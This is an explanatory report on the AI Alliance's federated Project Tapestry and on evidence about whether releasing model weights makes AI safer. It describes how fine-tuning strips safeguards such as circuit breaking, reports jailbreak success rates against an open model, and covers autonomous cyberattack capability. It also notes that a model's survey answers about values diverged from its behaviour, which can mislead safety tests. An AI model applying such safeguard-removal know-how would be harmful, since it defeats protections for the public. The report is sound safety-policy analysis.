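Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56 and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48, so the partners return changes of +0.06 and −0.02. If the coordinator takes a simple average, the change is +0.02 and the new shared weight is 0.52. The coordinator does the same for every other weight, and can give some partners' changes more influence than others'.

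The data stays where it is, but this does not guarantee privacy, because weights can carry traces of the training examples. The AI Alliance considers its method less risky than sharing an update after every training step, because training for longer before sharing dilutes the effect of any one example. It does not claim formal privacy for the small prototype in its *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*.

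That prototype can reject poor updates and limit any one partner's influence. At a May planning workshop in Paris, Wampler also discussed keeping a history of contributions so the coordinator could undo a particular one, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. These measures should help with careless or domineering partners. A malicious partner might be harder to catch, because an update could improve the model's general performance while teaching it something harmful.

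#### What Milestone Zero showed

The first trials finished on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, an Indian public programme, and Monash University in Australia took part. The four sites, in India, Australia and the United States, exchanged only weights. When one site lost its connection, the others continued with the latest update they had.

The AI Alliance found that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This is a drawback for Tapestry's design, which relies on infrequent merging to cope with slow connections and give partners independence. The comparison was only between distributed runs, so it does not show how Tapestry would compare with training in one place.

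Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing power and network capacity than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If this happened at full scale, the model might mostly reflect the richest partners, which is what Tapestry is supposed to avoid.

In the most interesting result for safety, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but failed to significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A safety test that relied on asking a model about its values could presumably mislead in the same way. The Alliance published this result and made closing the gap between survey answers and behavior one of three aims for the next stage, scheduled for September to November.

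#### What depends on computing power

The AI Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt larger runs in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort would begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project has secured enough computing power, data and money. The Alliance announced that BharatGen had agreed in June to anchor India's part in the project. It does not appear to have published how much computing power partners have promised in total.

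The Alliance's 2026 campaign seeks $100 million in funding and 10,000 GPU-years of donated infrastructure, where one GPU-year is a single AI chip running for a year. The Alliance's design document estimates that training a frontier model centrally requires a budget of more than $200 million. Donated hardware would cover part of the difference, but partners would have to keep it running and connected for long periods. Tapestry has shown that institutions can train together, but it is far from showing that they can produce a frontier model.

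#### Safety testing and release decisions

Tapestry has a work group for safety testing but does not seem to have published a safety standard that a model must meet. The AI Alliance's *Work Groups* assigns safety tests, certification criteria and "release gates" (checks that a model must pass before release) to the evaluation and certification group. The security group handles threats and works to preserve safety measures during training, and a separate governance group handles decision rights. The technical site for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* still lists all of these groups as "provisional".

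It is also unclear who could stop a release. The launch plan was for a board of representatives from the main contributing organisations to govern the project, but the Alliance has not said publicly whether that board, the evaluation group or someone else would have the final say. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* charter left open even who decides how often to merge updates. Safety testing is not among the three aims for the stage after Milestone Zero, which are training with more sites, cultural alignment and data governance.

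Each partner owns its derivative of the shared model and can do its own safety work, so it would presumably decide for itself when to release that derivative. A consortium could refuse to publish an unsafe shared model, but under this design it would have little control over what partners did with a model they already had. The Alliance had described this limitation to NIST.

### The promised catalogue of safety tools

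The Alliance set out to build a catalogue of vetted safety tools, but it has something closer to a reading list. The safety and governance part of its overview has seven entries: the user guide, the three evaluation projects, DoomArena, the evaluation library Unitxt, and a link to the Coalition for Secure AI, a separate group that includes some Alliance members. The Alliance says Unitxt offers the world's largest catalogue of tools and data for benchmarking AI, but IBM develops it, and it covers AI performance in general.

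The overview explains what each tool is for but gives no vetting criteria and doesn't compare the tools' results. Safety BAT compares benchmarks, but only by how well they agree. A company building a customer-service agent could still find the tools useful, especially DoomArena. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model would find much less help, because none of the seven entries offers a way to keep safeguards in place once others can alter the model.

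## Does the evidence support the claim that openness makes AI safer?

Experts have not agreed on an answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the broadest recent assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that publishing a model's weights lets more people study the model and look for flaws, but also makes its safeguards easier to remove. For models too weak to be dangerous, they thought the benefits might outweigh the added risk. It is harder to judge whether this holds for more capable models.

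### Finding and fixing flaws

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a leading technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, so a company that adapted such a model for its own business could disable a safeguard by accident. The researchers could discover this only because they could alter the weights.

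*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons why researchers need open models. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, so other scientists cannot repeat experiments that used them. The filters on closed models can also block legitimate work, such as a 2022 simulation of human behaviour that had to include toxic speech. The paper's 25 authors include researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, both members of the AI Alliance, but their affiliations don't make these points less valid.

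However, outsiders who can inspect an open model may not do so. Bengio and colleagues conclude that open release makes outsiders more likely to find harmful flaws, but does not guarantee that they will.

The Alliance's argument resembles the case for open-source software, but the comparison is only partly right. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads code to find a bug. Outsiders mostly learn about a model by testing it, and they can do much of that through a closed developer's service, as the DoomArena researchers did. Some of the benefits the Alliance attributes to open models therefore come from openly shared tests rather than open weights.

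Published weights also don't necessarily show what data a model was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to find out whether a model has amplified a bias in it. Researchers also need to know what is in the data to tell whether a good test score reflects ability or just exposure to the questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller openness is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The inspection argument is strongest for models like that one, but most open releases disclose less.

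Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix than to find. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, as Bengio and colleagues note, the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the corrected version, and products built on the old one keep its flaws. Users of open-source software can also be slow to update, but most of them would be better off with the fix, while someone who wants harmful help from a model has a reason to keep the unsafe version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

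### What a release adds to the risk of misuse

A model can be dangerous without its release making the world much more dangerous. If it only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can find on Wikipedia, publishing it changes little. Marginal risk, the standard that the Alliance urged on NIST, counts only what a release adds to existing dangers. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for applying it to a particular kind of misuse:

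1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework for assessing the risk that open models add, and found six incomplete. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

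Kapoor and colleagues also examined two cases. They found that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. But they found that open image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. These models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce images of a specific person, and there were already victims.

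The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered the same question for the White House in July 2024. It compared restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". This was a victory for supporters of open models, but NTIA's fact sheet (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems". According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency also called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, and said that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models. The report is therefore not evidence that the much more capable models of late 2026 are safe to release.

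#### The problem of the moving baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and that a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. Five developers then each release a model that adds 0.2 points:

| Release (invented numbers) | Total risk | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
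|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

If the regulator compares each model with the previous one, all five pass and the risk doubles. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect but do not quantify it.

The obvious reply is to keep the baseline fixed. The six-step framework doesn't require a comparison with the latest release, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow other baselines. If the regulator measured from the original 1%, the second release would exceed the limit.

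A fixed baseline is harder to apply than it looks from the arithmetic, though its problems don't justify comparing each model with the last. It turns away the second developer partly because of what the first one did. Blocking the second model might also prevent little harm if it only offers attackers what they can already get from the first. And a limit on total risk would have to bind every important developer, including those abroad.

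Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether safeguards can survive release

Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker has less to recover.

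#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of this idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They left one model's training data unfiltered and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a long list, or about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a second program to check flagged documents late in training and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

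The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, scoring no better than chance on the harder of two question formats. Their other abilities did not measurably suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, but the models remained substantially resistant. Attackers could typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

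This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. The greater obstacle may be finding good training material. The set of fairly harmless questions and documents they used as a stand-in cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when someone both trained the model further and supplied the information. The models were also small, text-only and weaker than others of their size. Filtering seems to work better for specific knowledge than for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse.

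Developers have begun to use such methods in their releases. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI adopted some of them for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions retrained to be harmful did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

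| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One plausible reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, on a coding test, and it would be hard to remove the ability to attack software from a model that good at writing it. Facts about dangerous biology are easier to isolate because they come from a small share of the training documents. The tests also used the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't measure how it would perform if someone tried to restore what was removed.

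The table also gives a real example of the baseline problem. On this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no more hacking ability than DeepSeek's model, but more than twice as much as Moonshot's previous release.

#### How closed models compare

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has a commercial interest in the comparison. The GLM-5.3 result also reflects only one developer's safeguards, so it doesn't show the best that open developers can achieve.

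Closed models also carry risks. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to bypass AI safeguards in general still succeed at a high rate, and that thieves could steal a closed model's weights, although there was no confirmed public case by December 2025. But a closed developer can still respond after a safeguard fails, unlike an open developer, who has to get everything right before release.

### Attackers and defenders

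Even if safeguards fail, openness could make people safer overall by helping defenders more than attackers. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, the separate coalition for cyber defence, made this argument at its launch in July 2026. Its members, more than 40 technology companies, also opposed calls to restrict open models (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*). OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, according to Sweezy.

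Like Meta and IBM in their joint statement that month, the coalition argues that defenders need access to the best models. Begeek's *Nvidia pousse les gouvernements à protéger l'IA ouverte* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, where open models helped detect and counter attacks when closed ones blocked access. Security teams routinely search programs for weaknesses, but attackers start the same way, so a closed model's filters may block both. A team with an open model avoids those filters and does not have to send sensitive data to another company.

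But attackers get the same benefits. The most capable hacking models are closed, so a developer can choose to give them to defenders first. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

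#### How far open models trail

The length of this head start depends on how quickly open models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index and counting the days since a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Mozilla measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cyber skills.

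| What is compared | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, best US open model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be wider, because companies may have stronger models they have not released. Even so, these estimates imply that defenders have only a few months to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model can exploit, and to persuade users to install the fixes.

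The lag of open models behind closed ones weakens both sides' arguments somewhat, because attackers and defenders who rely on open models are not using the strongest tools. An open release is therefore less alarming than the abilities of the best closed models might suggest, but it is also less useful to defenders. A hospital or small software company that cannot get early access to a closed model receives an open one on the same day as the attackers. For such defenders, the best policy might be wider access to closed models rather than more open releases.

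So far there is little public evidence that open models have caused a disaster. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which model they used.

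The general balance between attack and defence is also uncertain. Defenders have to worry about every flaw while an attacker needs only one, but defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them continuously. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of marginal risk in 2024 rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in AI would not change the balance dramatically. Both assumptions look weaker now that an open model can build complete attacks by itself.

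The argument is weaker still outside computing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning of it, but protecting a population from a new pathogen takes far longer, even if defenders have the same model as the attacker.
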